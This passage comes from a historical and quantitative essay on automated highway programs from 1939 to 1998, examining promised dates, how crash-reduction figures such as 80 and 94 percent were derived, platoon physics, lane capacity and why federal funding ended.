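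During the 1960s the emphasis moved from safety to traffic. At its second Futurama, in 1964, General Motors still promised that cars would move "swiftly, safely and surely" while drivers read or talked. But the exhibit also had a control tower that steered groups of cars at equal intervals, which *Look* magazine described as a way to expand the capacity of a three-lane expressway. The new interstates were filling up, and researchers increasingly judged automation by how many cars a lane could carry. Research in the 1970s treated safety mostly as a limit on capacity. Ohio State studied safe spacing between cars, which doesn't show how many deaths automation would prevent.

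Federal officials joined the two promises in the 1990s. Rodney Slater announced the consortium in an October 1993 speech, citing rising traffic and the nation's desire for safer roads. He argued that the abilities of "the person in the driver's seat" would limit the gains from any other improvement. Lay and colleagues gave the fullest version in a July 1996 report to Congress on the program, written for the Department of Transportation. They compared the program's likely effect to that of the jet engine on aviation, and passed on a contractor's estimate that automated lanes could be up to 80 percent safer. They also listed "no collisions under normal operation" as a goal.

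That goal was narrower than Bel Geddes's claim that collisions would be impossible, because it covered only normal operation. The definition of normal operation excluded any system malfunction and any intrusion from outside, for which the example was an earthquake. On a dedicated lane with no human drivers, those two exclusions cover most of the ways a crash could start. The goal therefore ruled out mainly crashes caused by faulty design, such as a control rule that lets cars follow too closely for their brakes. Because it set no limit on the rate of malfunctions, a system could meet the goal and still kill more people than ordinary freeways if its parts failed often enough. Lay and colleagues did promise designs that would make failures less severe, and they listed "How Safe is Safe?" among the remaining challenges.

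Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road*, a trade article from the fall of 1997, omitted such qualifications. It told its readers, many of them state and local officials, that computer-steered vehicles should eliminate up to 90 percent of car accidents. Kyle Nelson, the chief information officer of California's transportation department, explained that driver error caused 90 percent of accidents. His own claim was less specific, that warning the driver or taking over the controls would "save a lot of lives". The article treated the share of crashes that involve driver error as the share that automation would prevent.

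The article also reported that no vehicle had crashed or broken down in San Diego. Wetmore, who watched the demonstration and rode in two of its scenarios, wrote that drivers used their emergency "disengage" buttons more than once. Overpass shadows interfered with some of the camera-guided cars, and the organizers stopped all runs in bad weather.

General Motors's own engineers were more guarded before a professional audience. In *Automated Highways in the US*, Fruechte, Briggs and Shillingford (1998) put congestion first and deaths second, and called automated highways a "possible" solution.

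### The dates

Most of the promises came with a date, or at least a decade. The table sets them beside what happened.

| Who promised, and when | What they promised | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Bel Geddes, 1939–40 | Motorways with radio-controlled spacing | 1960 | Wire-guided test cars and scale models |
| Car industry experts in *Business Week*, 1958 | Complete electronic control | 1973–78 | Track tests and paper studies |
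| General Motors, for the Department of Transportation, around 1980 | Designs ready for deployment | 1990–2000 | Federal funding stopped in 1980 |
| Congress, 1991 | A first fully automated roadway or test track in operation | 1997 | A four-day demonstration on closed carpool lanes |
| Federal Highway Administration, 1992 | Deployment by carmakers and highway agencies | Late 2000s | No deployment |
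| Department of Transportation, 1993 | A tested prototype of the national system | 2002 | The consortium lost its funding before choosing a design |
| The consortium's program, as reported in 1997 | Automated highways in public use | 2020 | No public network |

Some of these dates were meant more seriously than others. Bel Geddes wrote that he had "arbitrarily dated" his system to 1960 and that it could be built at once. The 1958 forecast was a remark by unnamed "knowledgeable auto men". The 2002 date was a contractual plan that the press overstated. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was*, the Associated Press reported that the prototype highway should be running by 2002. Government Technology presented 2020 as a goal that Congress had mandated, but the 1991 act contains no such date.

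Only the 1997 deadline produced anything on time, and that was only a demonstration. The other promises put the automated highway 21 years away when made in 1939, 15 to 20 years away in 1958, and 23 years away in 1997. Wetmore writes that automated highways have been "only 20 years away" for more than 60 years. Someone who makes a 20-year promise will probably have changed jobs or retired when it falls due, but 20 years is short enough that the audience expects to benefit.

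### What the promises bought

The people who made these promises benefited well before the promises were due to be kept. General Motors drew attention to cars already in its showrooms. Wetmore argues that the company used its vision of the future to sell current cars, because people who came to the Motorama for the Firebird also saw that year's models. Buick was still doing this when it donated the eight LeSabres that ran as a platoon in San Diego and, that summer, issued a press release calling the LeSabre the perfect car for an automatic highway.

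For engineers and officials, the promises brought money and allies. In the late 1980s a group of transportation engineers and officials called Mobility 2000 won the Department's backing and persuaded Congress to write intelligent highways into the 1991 act. The 1996 report to Congress requested continued support beyond the 1997 demonstration and a further phase of operational tests. It also cited the 20 percent share paid by the consortium's non-federal members as a sign that the new markets were promising. That reasoning is partly circular, since the members had joined because of the promise that their joining was used to support.

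Peter Norton, a historian of the automobile in American cities, traces these promises to the 1920s in *Autonorama* (2021), which Resilience's *Zero crashes, zero congestion, zero emissions* (2021) reviews sympathetically. City residents were angry about pedestrian deaths, and many cities were considering severe limits on cars. Carmakers, dealers, oil companies and road builders needed years of public spending on roads, but no single year's spending would visibly improve anything, so they advertised a distant, perfected future. "The promise of future perfection can buy tolerance of present affliction," Norton writes. In his account, the industry renewed the promise about once a generation: at the 1939 fair, at the 1964 fair, in the intelligent highways of the 1990s, and in the driverless-car publicity of the past two decades. Each time, it offered more driving on better roads as the remedy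 for crashes and congestion.

Norton's best evidence that the industry's interests shaped the promise is that American carmakers did not embrace electronic tolls that rise at busy times. Research in the 1990s produced this workable way to reduce congestion, and European cities have since used it successfully, but it does not encourage people to buy cars.

His pattern fits the big exhibitions better than the research. Ohio State and PATH also worked in years without fairs or publicity campaigns. University engineers had grants and careers at stake, but no cars to sell. Evans, who worked for General Motors, says the same forecasts of fast travel with electronically controlled distances between cars have appeared in every decade since the 1930s.

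The sociology of expectations offers a more general account of what such promises do. Harro van Lente set out much of it in his thesis *Promising Technology* (1993), and Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and colleagues surveyed the field in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). Their central idea is that a statement about a future technology changes the chances of that technology being developed, because it attracts money, recruits collaborators and steers researchers toward particular problems. Van Lente also described how a promise becomes a requirement once others accept it. The 1991 act is a clear case, because Congress turned engineers' promise that automated highways were feasible into a 1997 deadline that the consortium had to meet.

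On this account, a promise can succeed by winning support, whether or not the technology ever arrives, and nobody has to lie for that to happen.

### Who objected

Every period had doubters, though few attacked the safety promise directly. In 1939 Robert Moses, who ran New York's parks and parkways, dismissed the Futurama's transcontinental highways as "plain bunk", and President Roosevelt reportedly agreed. In 1958 *Business Week* reported that highway officials had "screamed" at the thought of tearing up new roads to lay guidance cables. The magazine also expected the driver, "the nut that holds the wheel", to delay the full triumph of electronics.

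The best-known critic of the 1990s program was Marcia Lowe of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research organization. In December 1993, two months after Slater's speech, she argued in a *Washington Post* article quoted by Smithsonian magazine that smart cars and highways could make traffic problems worse. She was astonished that nobody had organized against the idea. She wrote that government spending would exceed $40 billion over 20 years, compared with $30 billion for the first ten years of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program. That is about $2 billion a year against $3 billion, and her figure covered the whole field of intelligent vehicles and highways, of which automated highways were a small part. But her complaint about the lack of scrutiny was sound, because the automated highway program had no outside reviewers until 1997.

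When the reviewers did ask, Hank Dittmar of the Surface Transportation Policy Project, which lobbied on federal transportation policy, wrote to the committee in October 1997 that smoother traffic could increase emissions of nitrogen oxides, and that new capacity soon fills up as people change routes and make extra trips. The committee also reported that some highway safety experts expected only marginal safety gains, because the urban freeways where automation would start have relatively few of the worst crashes. That objection directly challenged the safety promise, but it appeared in print only in 1998, after the Department had decided to withdraw the money.

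### Were the forecasts sincere?

There is good evidence that the promoters were sincere. Zworykin, Lawrence Hafstad of General Motors and William Spreitzer, who later directed the company's work on intelligent transportation, spent a fair part of their careers on the idea. They also had reasons to trust big forecasts. Moses and Roosevelt had been wrong about the highways. General Motors had predicted 38 million vehicles on American roads by 1960, and the country reached that number 12 years early. Parts of the automated car were already going on sale. Power steering became standard on Chevrolets in 1954, and General Motors introduced cruise control in 1958, so an engineer could honestly believe that the rest would follow.

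Company spokesmen were sometimes careful as well. William Mitchell, General Motors's head of styling, said of the 1964 exhibit that the company was claiming only that all these things could be done, not that they would be. In 1997, when the consortium was reluctant to publish official dates, many people in the program told Wetmore that a substantial network was 20 to 30 years away. Their private estimate was about the same as the public one, which suggests that they were not knowingly misleading anybody.

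Sincere forecasts can still be biased. Unbiased forecasters should give some dates that turn out too late, yet every date in the table for a working public system was too early. These misses all concern one event that has not happened, so they are weaker evidence of bias than separate errors would be. But the later forecasters knew about the earlier misses and still predicted a system roughly as many years ahead. Selection may explain part of this, because people who thought an automated highway was 80 years away had little reason to join the program, and reporters had little reason to quote them.

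Evans thinks engineers focused on the wrong technical problem. Electronics improved enormously after 1939, but he argues that the obstacle to running private cars a few feet apart at high speed was always the grip between tire and road. Grip varies with worn or underinflated tires and with patches of oil or ice, so two cars given the same command to brake will not stop in the same distance. PATH's eight Buicks held their spacing in 1997, but they were identical, carefully prepared cars on a road that crews inspected between runs. If Evans is right, faster computers did little to make automated highways feasible, even though they made them seem closer each decade.

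## Where did the safety figures come from, and does the argument behind them hold?

In 1996, Lay and colleagues told Congress that automated lanes could be up to 80 percent safer. Engineers at Calspan, one of the precursor contractors, had calculated that figure by taking data on the causes of crashes and assuming that automation would remove most of them. Nobody had measured the safety of an automated highway, because none existed. Supporters of driverless cars made much the same inference from newer data in the 2010s, and its weak points were already visible in the 1994 reports.

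### The Indiana study

In the 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration paid researchers at Indiana University to find out why crashes happen. Their final report, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*, appeared in 1979. The researchers investigated at three levels of depth. They collected police reports and other background data, sent technicians to more than 2,000 crashes, and had a team of specialists examine 420 of them closely.

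The specialists called a factor a certain cause if they had no doubt that removing it would have prevented the crash, and a probable cause if they were less sure. Human factors, such as inattention and excessive speed, were certain causes of about 71 percent of the 420 crashes, and certain or probable causes of about 93 percent. For the road and weather the two figures were about 12 and 34 percent, and for vehicle defects about 4.5 and 13 percent. The figures for certain or probable causes add up to roughly 140 percent because many crashes had more than one cause.

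Lay and colleagues attributed the figure of about 90 percent to the Indiana study, so they were using the looser count. In a passage on crash avoidance they called human error a contributing factor more than 90 percent of the time, but in their opening case for automation they described drivers' limitations as "accounting for" about 90 percent of crashes. If a tired driver slides off an icy, badly marked curve, both the tiredness and the curve contributed to the crash. Saying that tiredness accounts for the crash leaves out the option of fixing the curve.

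### How Calspan reached 26 to 85 percent

Calspan's overview volume, which the Federal Highway Administration published in November 1994, gives a range because the engineers made two separate calculations.

The low figure is based on a national sample of police reports from 1992. It uses a count of the vehicles in Interstate collisions where the police had recorded a vehicle defect, an impaired driver or bad weather.

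| | Urban | Suburban | Rural | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in Interstate collisions | 252,362 | 182,028 | 67,733 | 502,123 |
| Share with a defect or an impaired driver | 11.2% | 12.7% | 26.6% | 13.8% |
| Share after adding bad weather | 26.0% | 32.5% | 45.7% | 31% |

The low estimate, in the bottom row, omits the ordinary mistakes of sober, healthy drivers, so it understates what a perfect system could prevent. But police officers record rain without deciding whether it caused the crash, and rain, snow and fog account for more than half of the estimate. Counting those crashes as prevented assumes that automated cars would drive safely in weather in which people crash. Excluding weather, the urban figure is 11 percent.

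For the high figure the engineers turned to the Indiana data and a 1993 study of rear-end crashes. They assumed that automatic control, together with constant monitoring of the vehicle, would remove every human cause, every vehicle cause and 80 percent of the environmental ones. The Indiana study's certain causes give

$$70.7 + 4.5 + 0.8 \times 12.4 \approx 85 \text{ percent},$$

which is very probably how Calspan got its number. The addition is correct only if no crash had two certain causes, since such a crash would count twice. The Indiana crashes also happened on all kinds of roads, and Calspan applied the result unchanged to urban, suburban and rural Interstates.

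The 85 percent figure looks too high for rural Interstates, even on the program's own evidence. Battelle, another contractor, studied Minnesota's freeways for the Federal Highway Administration's *Urban and Rural AHS Comparison* (1995; AHS stands for automated highway system) and found that a quarter of accidents on rural freeways there were collisions with animals. Calspan's engineers thought that animals and debris might be as much of a problem on an automated highway as on an ordinary one. If automated cars hit animals as often as human drivers do, automation could prevent at most 75 percent of Minnesota's rural freeway accidents.

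Battelle separately estimated that partial automation, with collision avoidance and lane following, would cut freeway accidents by at least 30 percent in urban areas and 25 percent in rural areas, or about 71,000 accidents a year. Its minimum for partial automation in urban areas was higher than Calspan's minimum for full automation, which suggests that both estimates were rough.

Calspan's engineers acknowledged the largest omission in their estimates: they left out any extra collisions caused by higher speeds and shorter gaps between cars, although these were much of the reason for building the system. The engineers also assumed that the system would handle every malfunction safely in all circumstances. The range of 26 to 85 percent therefore describes an automated highway that never causes a crash.

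### What reached Congress

The number appears in at least three places in the report by Lay and colleagues, always as "up to 80 percent" without the low end of the range: the executive summary, the chapter on the program's vision, and the summary of the precursor findings. Their maximum may be 80 percent rather than 85 because they cited a different volume of Calspan's report. Elsewhere in the vision chapter, they credited Calspan with projections of "double or triple" today's safety. Tripling safety would mean a 67 percent cut, whereas an 80 percent cut makes a road five times as safe.

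The vision chapter kept the important condition that the 80 percent would hold if the number of vehicle and system failures, and of intrusions from outside, did not change. The other two passages omit this condition, though both warn that researchers still had to learn how drivers would interact with the system.

The condition was hard to meet, because an automated car can fail in every way an ordinary car can, and its sensors, radios, computers and steering motors can fail too. Calspan's engineers had tried to work out how to meet it in the Federal Highway Administration's *AHS Malfunction and Safety Analysis* (1994). They estimated that an ordinary car pulls over with a fault about once in 1,000 hours of driving, and conjectured that better maintenance and inspection could halve that rate to one in 2,000. They then allowed the automatic equipment one failure in 2,000 hours as well, which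 brought the total back to the present rate. So "the same as today" was a design target, and it depended on ordinary cars becoming twice as reliable.

Delco, another of the precursor contractors, gave the most direct warning. In the Federal Highway Administration's *AHS Safety Issues* (1994), its engineers wrote that the general assumption that removing human error would greatly improve safety "may be valid", provided that the system operated in isolation from all outside influences and its special equipment caused no more failures than human error did.

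No real highway is isolated from weather, debris and other people's cars. The condition on equipment is also weaker than it sounds. It would be met even if equipment failures caused as many crashes as drivers used to, and the road would then be no safer. For an 80 percent improvement, dangerous equipment failures would have to be far rarer than dangerous driver errors.

Delco also warned that an uncontrolled vehicle breaking through the barrier into the automated lane could be catastrophic, and that preventing this could raise the cost of the system dramatically. Steering was the hardest function to back up. The engineers also wanted detailed statistics linking malfunctions to incidents before anyone decided which failures were the most dangerous. Lay and colleagues did discuss debris and the cost of reliability among the challenges ahead, but a reader who remembered only the 80 percent figure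 would not have known that it depended on solving them.

### The claim as a formula

The claim is easier to check as an equation. Let $R$ be the present crash rate per mile, $p$ the share of present crashes that automation prevents, and $A$ the rate of new crashes that automation causes. Then

$$R_{\text{new}} = R\,(1-p) + A.$$

In the human-error argument, $p$ equals the share of crashes that involve human error, and $A$ is zero. Both assumptions can be wrong. A machine prevents a crash only if it does better than the driver in that situation, so $p$ can be much smaller than the share involving human error. And automation improves safety only if $A$ is smaller than $pR$.

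Calspan's own figures show how small $A$ has to be. Its rate for urban Interstates was 1.33 vehicles in collisions per million miles. The high estimate of the benefit, an 85 percent cut, would prevent 1.13 of these, and the low estimate, 26 percent, would prevent 0.35. At 60 miles per hour, one automation failure every 2,000 hours is one every 120,000 miles, or 8.3 per million miles. The high estimate of the benefit would therefore disappear if one failure in seven put a vehicle into a collision, and the low estimate if one in 24 did. If each such crash involved three vehicles, as it might in a platoon, the thresholds would be about one in 22 and one in 72.

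Calspan's engineers expected backup equipment and breakdown lanes to make most failures harmless, and they may have been right, since a car whose radar fails can often stop. But the estimate of 26 to 85 percent depends on only a very small fraction of failures being dangerous, and nobody had measured that fraction.

New crashes can also come from situations that people handle well. Crash records include only the times human drivers failed. Calspan noticed this with objects in the road, where the statistics count the cars that hit something but not the drivers who avoided it. An automated car could avoid every type of crash in the records and still hit things that people routinely steer around.

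### Why closer cars might crash more gently

Engineers had an answer to the worry about short gaps. If two cars travel at the same speed and the one in front brakes harder, the difference between their speeds grows. Cars that are very close touch before the difference becomes large, and when they are far apart the rear car has room to stop, so the worst impacts happen at distances in between.

Suppose the front car brakes at $b_1$, the rear car brakes at a lower rate $b_2$, and both start braking at the same moment. If they touch while both are still moving, the speed of the impact is

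$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,(b_1-b_2)\,d},$$

where $d$ is the gap. Delco gave the braking ability of modern cars on good dry pavement as 0.7 to 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity (g). The table applies the two extremes to cars traveling at 105 kilometers per hour, the approximate speed of the San Diego platoon.

| Gap (meters) | Impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 6.5 | 18 |
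| 10.7 | 23 (the worst case) |
| 12 | 18 |
| 14 | no impact |

The platoon argument is physically sound, but it favors gaps of about a meter, which few passengers would find comfortable. The 6.5-meter gap used in San Diego is closer to the gap that produces the worst collisions than to the short gaps that keep them mild.

Delco's engineers studied a harsher emergency in which two cars traveling at 161 kilometers per hour both braked at 1 g, and the rear car reacted late. With a gap of 1 meter, the impact speed was about 16 kilometers per hour, and it never exceeded 18 at any gap. Airbags of the time did not deploy at such speeds, so seat belts would have to protect the passengers.

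Calspan found that rear-end crashes sent people to the hospital for treatment even when the vehicle's speed changed by only 6 to 10 miles per hour. In a collision, the lighter car's speed changes more. Delco's example paired a 650-kilogram Daihatsu with a loaded Lincoln Town Car of 2,430 kilograms. If they collided at a relative speed of about 10 miles per hour and moved on together, the Daihatsu's speed would change by about 8 miles per hour, within the range Calspan found. Delco concluded that platoons should not mix trucks with small cars. It also proposed coordinated braking, in which a radio command slows the whole platoon at one rate so that the gaps stay constant. That might prevent the impacts altogether, but the engineers wrote that nobody had fully explored it.

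### Safety or capacity

The same equations give the number of cars a lane can carry. To be sure of stopping without any contact, the rear car needs a gap of

$$d_0 = \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_2}-\frac{1}{b_1}\right),$$

plus the distance it covers before its brakes act. If that delay is negligible and the cars brake at 0.7 and 0.9 g, the gap at 105 kilometers per hour is about 14 meters, and a lane of 5-meter cars carries about 5,600 an hour. If worn tires or a wet patch cut the rear car's braking to 0.5 g, the gap grows to about 38 meters and the flow falls to about 2,400. Lay and colleagues put the capacity of a modern freeway lane with human drivers at up to 2,200. A modest change in the assumption about tires therefore removes nearly all the gain.

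This sensitivity helps to explain why the highest platoon flow in the consortium's models was almost five times the lowest. Summaries usually gave simpler figures. Lay and colleagues repeated the usual claim that a lane would carry two to three times as many vehicles. A federal database entry for a precursor summary by Stevens (1995), in *Summary and Assessment of Findings From the Precursor Analysis of Automated Highway*, lists a 300 percent increase in throughput from platoons, which would mean four times as many vehicles. William Stevens was also one of Lay's co-authors, so the entry may have mistakenly put "by 300 percent" for "to 300 percent".

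The most careful comparison of automated and human driving from this period is *Safety and capacity analysis of automated and manual highway systems* (1998), by Jason Carbaugh, Datta Godbole and Raja Sengupta of the University of California, Berkeley. They compared how often and how severely cars would hit the car ahead when it braked hard, and found automated driving safer than even the most alert human drivers at similar speeds and capacities. They also compared four automated designs, which differed in how much information the cars shared and how they spaced themselves.

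Their result supports the idea that automation can reduce rear-end crashes, since a computer reacts faster than a person and doesn't get distracted. But it covers only that type of crash, with the equipment working and at similar capacity. A designer can use a computer's faster reactions to make the present gaps safer or to shorten them, but shortening them gives up some of the safety. Officials usually promised the full gain in both safety and capacity. Rear-end crashes also cause fewer deaths than their number suggests. They made up 51 percent of accidents on Minnesota's urban freeways, but Calspan found that they caused under 15 percent of fatal injuries on Interstates. More than half of those fatal injuries came from crashes that involved no other moving vehicle, such as rollovers and cars leaving the road. Automatic steering might prevent many of these, with or without platoons.

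### Most deaths happened on other roads

Even a correct figure for automated lanes says little about the national death toll, because it applies only to travel on those lanes. Urban Interstates had only 5 percent of fatal crashes on their nearly 15 percent of travel, by the Transportation Research Board's figures. If every mile of urban Interstate became automated, and the 80 percent held for fatal crashes, the national reduction would be

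$$0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04,$$

or 4 percent. With about 40,000 road deaths a year, and assuming that deaths follow the same pattern as fatal crashes, that is roughly 1,600 lives. This would be a large benefit, but far from what a reader might infer from "80 percent safer". At Calspan's low figure of 26 percent the reduction is 1.3 percent, or about 500 lives.

The effect on traffic could raise or lower the total. The committee noted that automated highways would interest safety experts more if they drew many drivers away from dangerous roads. The figures above imply that urban Interstates had about a third of the average fatal-crash rate per mile, while all other roads together had about 1.12 times the average. A driver who moved a trip from an average other road to an urban Interstate would cut the risk by about 70 percent even without automation. Much of the gain from such a shift would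 come from the freeway's barriers and ramps.

Extra traffic would add fatal crashes. Suppose that every two additional miles on automated lanes bring one additional mile on ordinary roads, as people drive to and from the ramps. Only the automated miles would be very safe, so a rise of about 43 percent in urban Interstate traffic would add enough fatal crashes to cancel the 4 percent. The planners hoped to double or triple the flow. People would gain from the extra trips, and each mile would be safer on average, but the number of deaths might not fall.

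Similar limits apply to automation sold car by car, because old cars stay on the road for years. AAA's *Examining Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies In Uncertain Future* (2023) estimated that driver-assistance features would prevent about 16 percent of crashes and 22 percent of crash deaths in the United States between 2021 and 2050. Its foreword calls for realistic expectations about the size and timing of the benefits.

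### The 94 percent

A newer figure followed the Indiana one in 2015, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, a two-page summary by Santokh Singh. Investigators had gone to 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and assigned each a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events that led to the crash. They assigned that reason to a driver in about 94 percent of crashes, and to vehicles, the environment and unknown causes in about 2 percent each. Singh warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

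Like Delco's, the warning had little effect. In its 2017 guidance on automated driving, *A Vision for Safety*, the Department of Transportation called human error the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes. But the survey had covered crashes to which an ambulance was sent, and most of those were not fatal. Carmakers, technology companies and reporters repeated the figure as the share of crashes that driverless cars could prevent.

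One of the critics' two main objections concerns what the number means. A method that records the last failure before a crash will usually identify the driver's, because the driver is the last person who could have done something. On a fast road with a crosswalk and no signal, the same kind of collision may happen every year, with a different driver's inattention recorded as the critical reason each time. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, called on the Department to stop using the figure because it excused everyone else from responsibility for safety.

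The other objection concerns $A$. In *A Reality Check on the 94 Percent Human Error Statistic for Automated Cars* (2018), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, argued that computers would make mistakes of their own. The dedicated lanes of the 1990s would at least have kept human drivers away from the automated system, but a driverless car on a city street can drive perfectly and still be in a crash that somebody else causes.

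Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a crash with five causes needs all of them, or at least the important ones, so removing the driver's error prevents it even if the bad road stays. The Indiana specialists used this test when they called a cause certain. The reply makes 94 percent a fair rough ceiling on $p$ for a fleet in which every car is automated. It doesn't show that any actual system would come near that ceiling, because replacing the driver helps only if the replacement makes fewer errors.

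### A third of crashes, or nearly three quarters?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by American car insurers, tried to estimate what share of crashes driverless cars would actually avoid. For *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby sorted the drivers' contributions to the crashes behind the 94 percent figure into five kinds: failing to perceive a hazard, misjudging what others would do, making bad decisions such as speeding, handling the car badly, and being incapacitated by alcohol, sleep or illness.

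They then assumed that driverless cars would perceive better than people and would never be incapacitated, but would otherwise make the same kinds of mistakes. Just under a quarter of the crashes involved only errors of perception, and a tenth involved incapacitation, so about a third of the crashes would disappear. Bad decisions played a part in about 40 percent of the crashes.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes many driverless-car companies, objected that the institute had no good reason to assume the cars would speed or break other traffic laws, since programmers can set the cars to obey them. By the group's reading of the study's categories, driverless cars could avoid about 72 percent of crashes.

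Both figures come from the same data but rest on different assumptions about how the car behaves. The group is right that a company can program a car to keep to the speed limit, and a third is probably too low for a car that does. But the institute's figure was conditional on how the car drove, and it was generous in assuming that the sensors would work and that the cars would cause no new kinds of crash. The 72 percent estimate keeps those two assumptions and adds lawful driving. It leaves $A$ at zero, as Calspan had done in 1994.

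Mueller and her colleagues focused mainly on the decisions. People speed because they want to arrive sooner, and companies that sell rides or cars have a reason to give customers what they want. The researchers concluded that driverless cars would deliver most of their possible benefit only if designers put safety ahead of the rider's preferences whenever the two conflicted.

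## Why did the programs stop?

The programs ended because their funders stopped paying for the work. As far as the record shows, none ended because of a crash, a failed demonstration or a finding that the cars were dangerous. Good evidence of the funders' reasons survives for the 1990s. For the 1950s and 1960s there are mainly engineers' remarks about cost, and for 1980 there is almost nothing.

### What RCA thought it would cost

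Bunk's history gives a price of $200,000 per lane-mile and says guided lanes would have added more than 40 percent to the cost of the Interstate system, but it cites no source for either figure. RCA's own estimate was much lower. Kilbon (1960), *Tomorrow's Thruway Is Here Today!*, describes for RCA's magazine a demonstration of a full-sized system on the company's track at Princeton. When visitors asked about the price, RCA officials guessed that the equipment might add 10 percent to the cost of building a highway, or roughly $100,000 per mile. On a four-lane road that is $25,000 per lane-mile, an eighth of Bunk's figure. American consumer prices rose about eightfold between 1960 and the late 2010s, so Bunk's figure may be RCA's guess in recent dollars, though that would not explain the 40 percent.

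The cars were probably the bigger expense. Estimates at Princeton ranged from $100 to $1,000 per car. *History of Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Auer, Feese and Lockwood, 2016), written for the Department of Transportation, gives the length of the planned Interstate network as 41,000 miles and the number of American vehicles in 1960 as nearly 75 million. At RCA's prices, equipping the whole network would have cost about $4 billion, and equipping all the vehicles would have cost between $7.5 billion and $75 billion. Not every car would have needed the equipment, but drivers would have had to pay for most of the system one car at a time.

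RCA engineers Zworykin and Flory wrote in *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, their paper on the Lincoln test, that nobody could suddenly convert thousands of miles of road and tens of millions of vehicles. They concluded that automatic and ordinary cars would have to mix freely at every stage, and that no single group could develop the system alone. A few years later George Brown, RCA's head of research and engineering, wrote in *Comments on an Electronic Highway* that complete control was possible on any highway "today", but that "economic problems of justification and growth" would keep it from spreading quickly.

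Brown asked the Commerce Department, which then handled federal highway matters, for a test road with five miles of equipped lane in each direction, but RCA never got it. He wanted the road partly to find out whether the benefits were worth the money, and he warned against proving that a technique worked at an unrealistic cost. He proposed leaving safety out of the main calculation and treating it as a "plus", because nobody could put a price on a life.

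RCA did sell the part of its system that needed no equipment in the car. Within weeks of the Princeton demonstration, it put its vehicle detector on the market, and highway agencies in Nebraska and New Jersey used the buried loops to count cars and trigger traffic lights. An agency could buy one detector for one intersection and benefit the same day. No first buyer of cable steering could benefit in this way. According to Bunk's history, demand for automatic driving was also weak, and carmakers were doing well by selling powerful cars that people enjoyed driving.

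Two related projects ran into similar trouble. In the mid-1960s General Motors built a system that used magnets in the road to tell drivers where they were. According to Auer and colleagues, the company could not find the resources to deploy it, and its two test cars never left GM's facilities. The federal Bureau of Public Roads tried route guidance by radio and dropped it in the 1970s because the roadside equipment cost too much. Germany and Japan deployed similar systems in that period, so the cost was not prohibitive everywhere.

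### The money stops in 1980

Ohio State's program and the Department of Transportation's funding for General Motors's study both ended in 1980. The Transportation Research Board's committee mentioned that the funding ended but gave no reason. Its reference list includes a volume of the General Motors analysis dated August 1981, so results were still coming out after the Department had stopped paying.

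The programs probably didn't stop because of bad results. Only a few years earlier, Calspan had judged automated highways better value than new lanes, and General Motors had recommended a design. The leader of the Ohio State work said in an interview, Vehicle Service Pros' *Technology Newsmaker Q&A Robert Fenton*, that the buried wire had worked well technically but that its expense and maintenance put people off. He also said that testing was hard. His team began on a rural road but left because the other cars made the work unsafe. It then used new highways before they opened to the public. When there was little unopened highway left, it asked Ohio's governor for a research center costing up to $3 million.

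Fenton's answer explains why nobody adopted the wire, but not why the Department stopped funding research that was moving from wires toward designs with little active equipment in the road. The available evidence does not show why the Department cancelled the research in 1980.

### The Department changes course, 1996 to 1998

The Department began to reconsider the 1990s program in late 1996, while the consortium was still planning the San Diego demonstration. In the spring of 1997 the administration sent Congress a bill to replace the 1991 act, and the bill did not extend the consortium's funding. Around the same time the Department told the consortium that it would put less weight on choosing a national design and more on equipment that carmakers could sell within about ten years. The new program, the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, was to develop devices that warn a driver of danger or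 briefly take control to prevent a crash. It largely extended work that the Department's safety agency had been doing alongside the consortium since the early 1990s.

The 1991 act expired in late 1997 before Congress passed a replacement. Congress extended it temporarily, which left the Department short of research money. In December 1997 the Department told the consortium that it would cut the funding and end all support on September 30, 1998, citing its changed priorities and the budget.

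The order of events suggests that the priorities mattered more than the shortfall. The Department had announced the change of direction months before the law lapsed, and the Transportation Research Board's committee thought the shortfall had only hastened the decision. Funding also returned in May 1998, when Congress passed the new law. By Auer and colleagues' figures, it provided $1.28 billion over six years for intelligent transportation systems, about twice as much as the 1991 act. The consortium still had more than four months of support left, but the Department let it end.

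### Why the consortium could not adapt

The consortium could have adapted to the new program, but its structure made that difficult. A steering board of top executives met about once a year to set policy. The oversight committee met about every two months and decided on direction and budgets by consensus, as the Department had required. A council of site managers ran the daily work.

Consensus suits a group whose main job is to agree, but it makes cutting a budget very hard. The consortium had a fixed membership and had divided the money among its members in advance, so dropping a line of research meant asking the organization doing it to agree to lose its funding. When the Department changed direction in the spring of 1997, the consortium was also busy preparing a demonstration that the law required by the end of the year.

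By that summer the consortium had put off choosing a national design and was looking for places to use automation early. Its proposals included snowplows that follow magnets under the snow, buses that steer themselves to the curb, and convoys of trucks with one alert driver in front. These were sensible ideas, since one owner would control both the vehicles and the route. But they came after the Department had begun planning a program centered on carmakers, and the committee concluded that the consortium as a whole was a poor fit for that program.

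### Cars without lanes, lanes without cars

The precursor teams had already warned that neither highway agencies nor car buyers would want to go first. A simple calculation shows how much the first agencies stood to lose. Suppose a highway has $n$ lanes in one direction, all full, and the state converts one of them to automated traffic. A fraction $f$ of the cars have the equipment and move into that lane. The other cars must fit into the remaining lanes, which requires

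$$(1-f)\,n \le n-1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \ge \frac{1}{n}.$$

On a highway with four lanes each way, converting one lane in each direction to automated driving makes traffic worse until a quarter of rush-hour cars have the equipment. With three lanes each way, the threshold is a third. The table uses the consortium's figure of 2,200 cars an hour for an ordinary lane and PATH's estimate of about 4,300 for an automated one. It assumes that the four lanes are full before the conversion, carrying 8,800 cars an hour.

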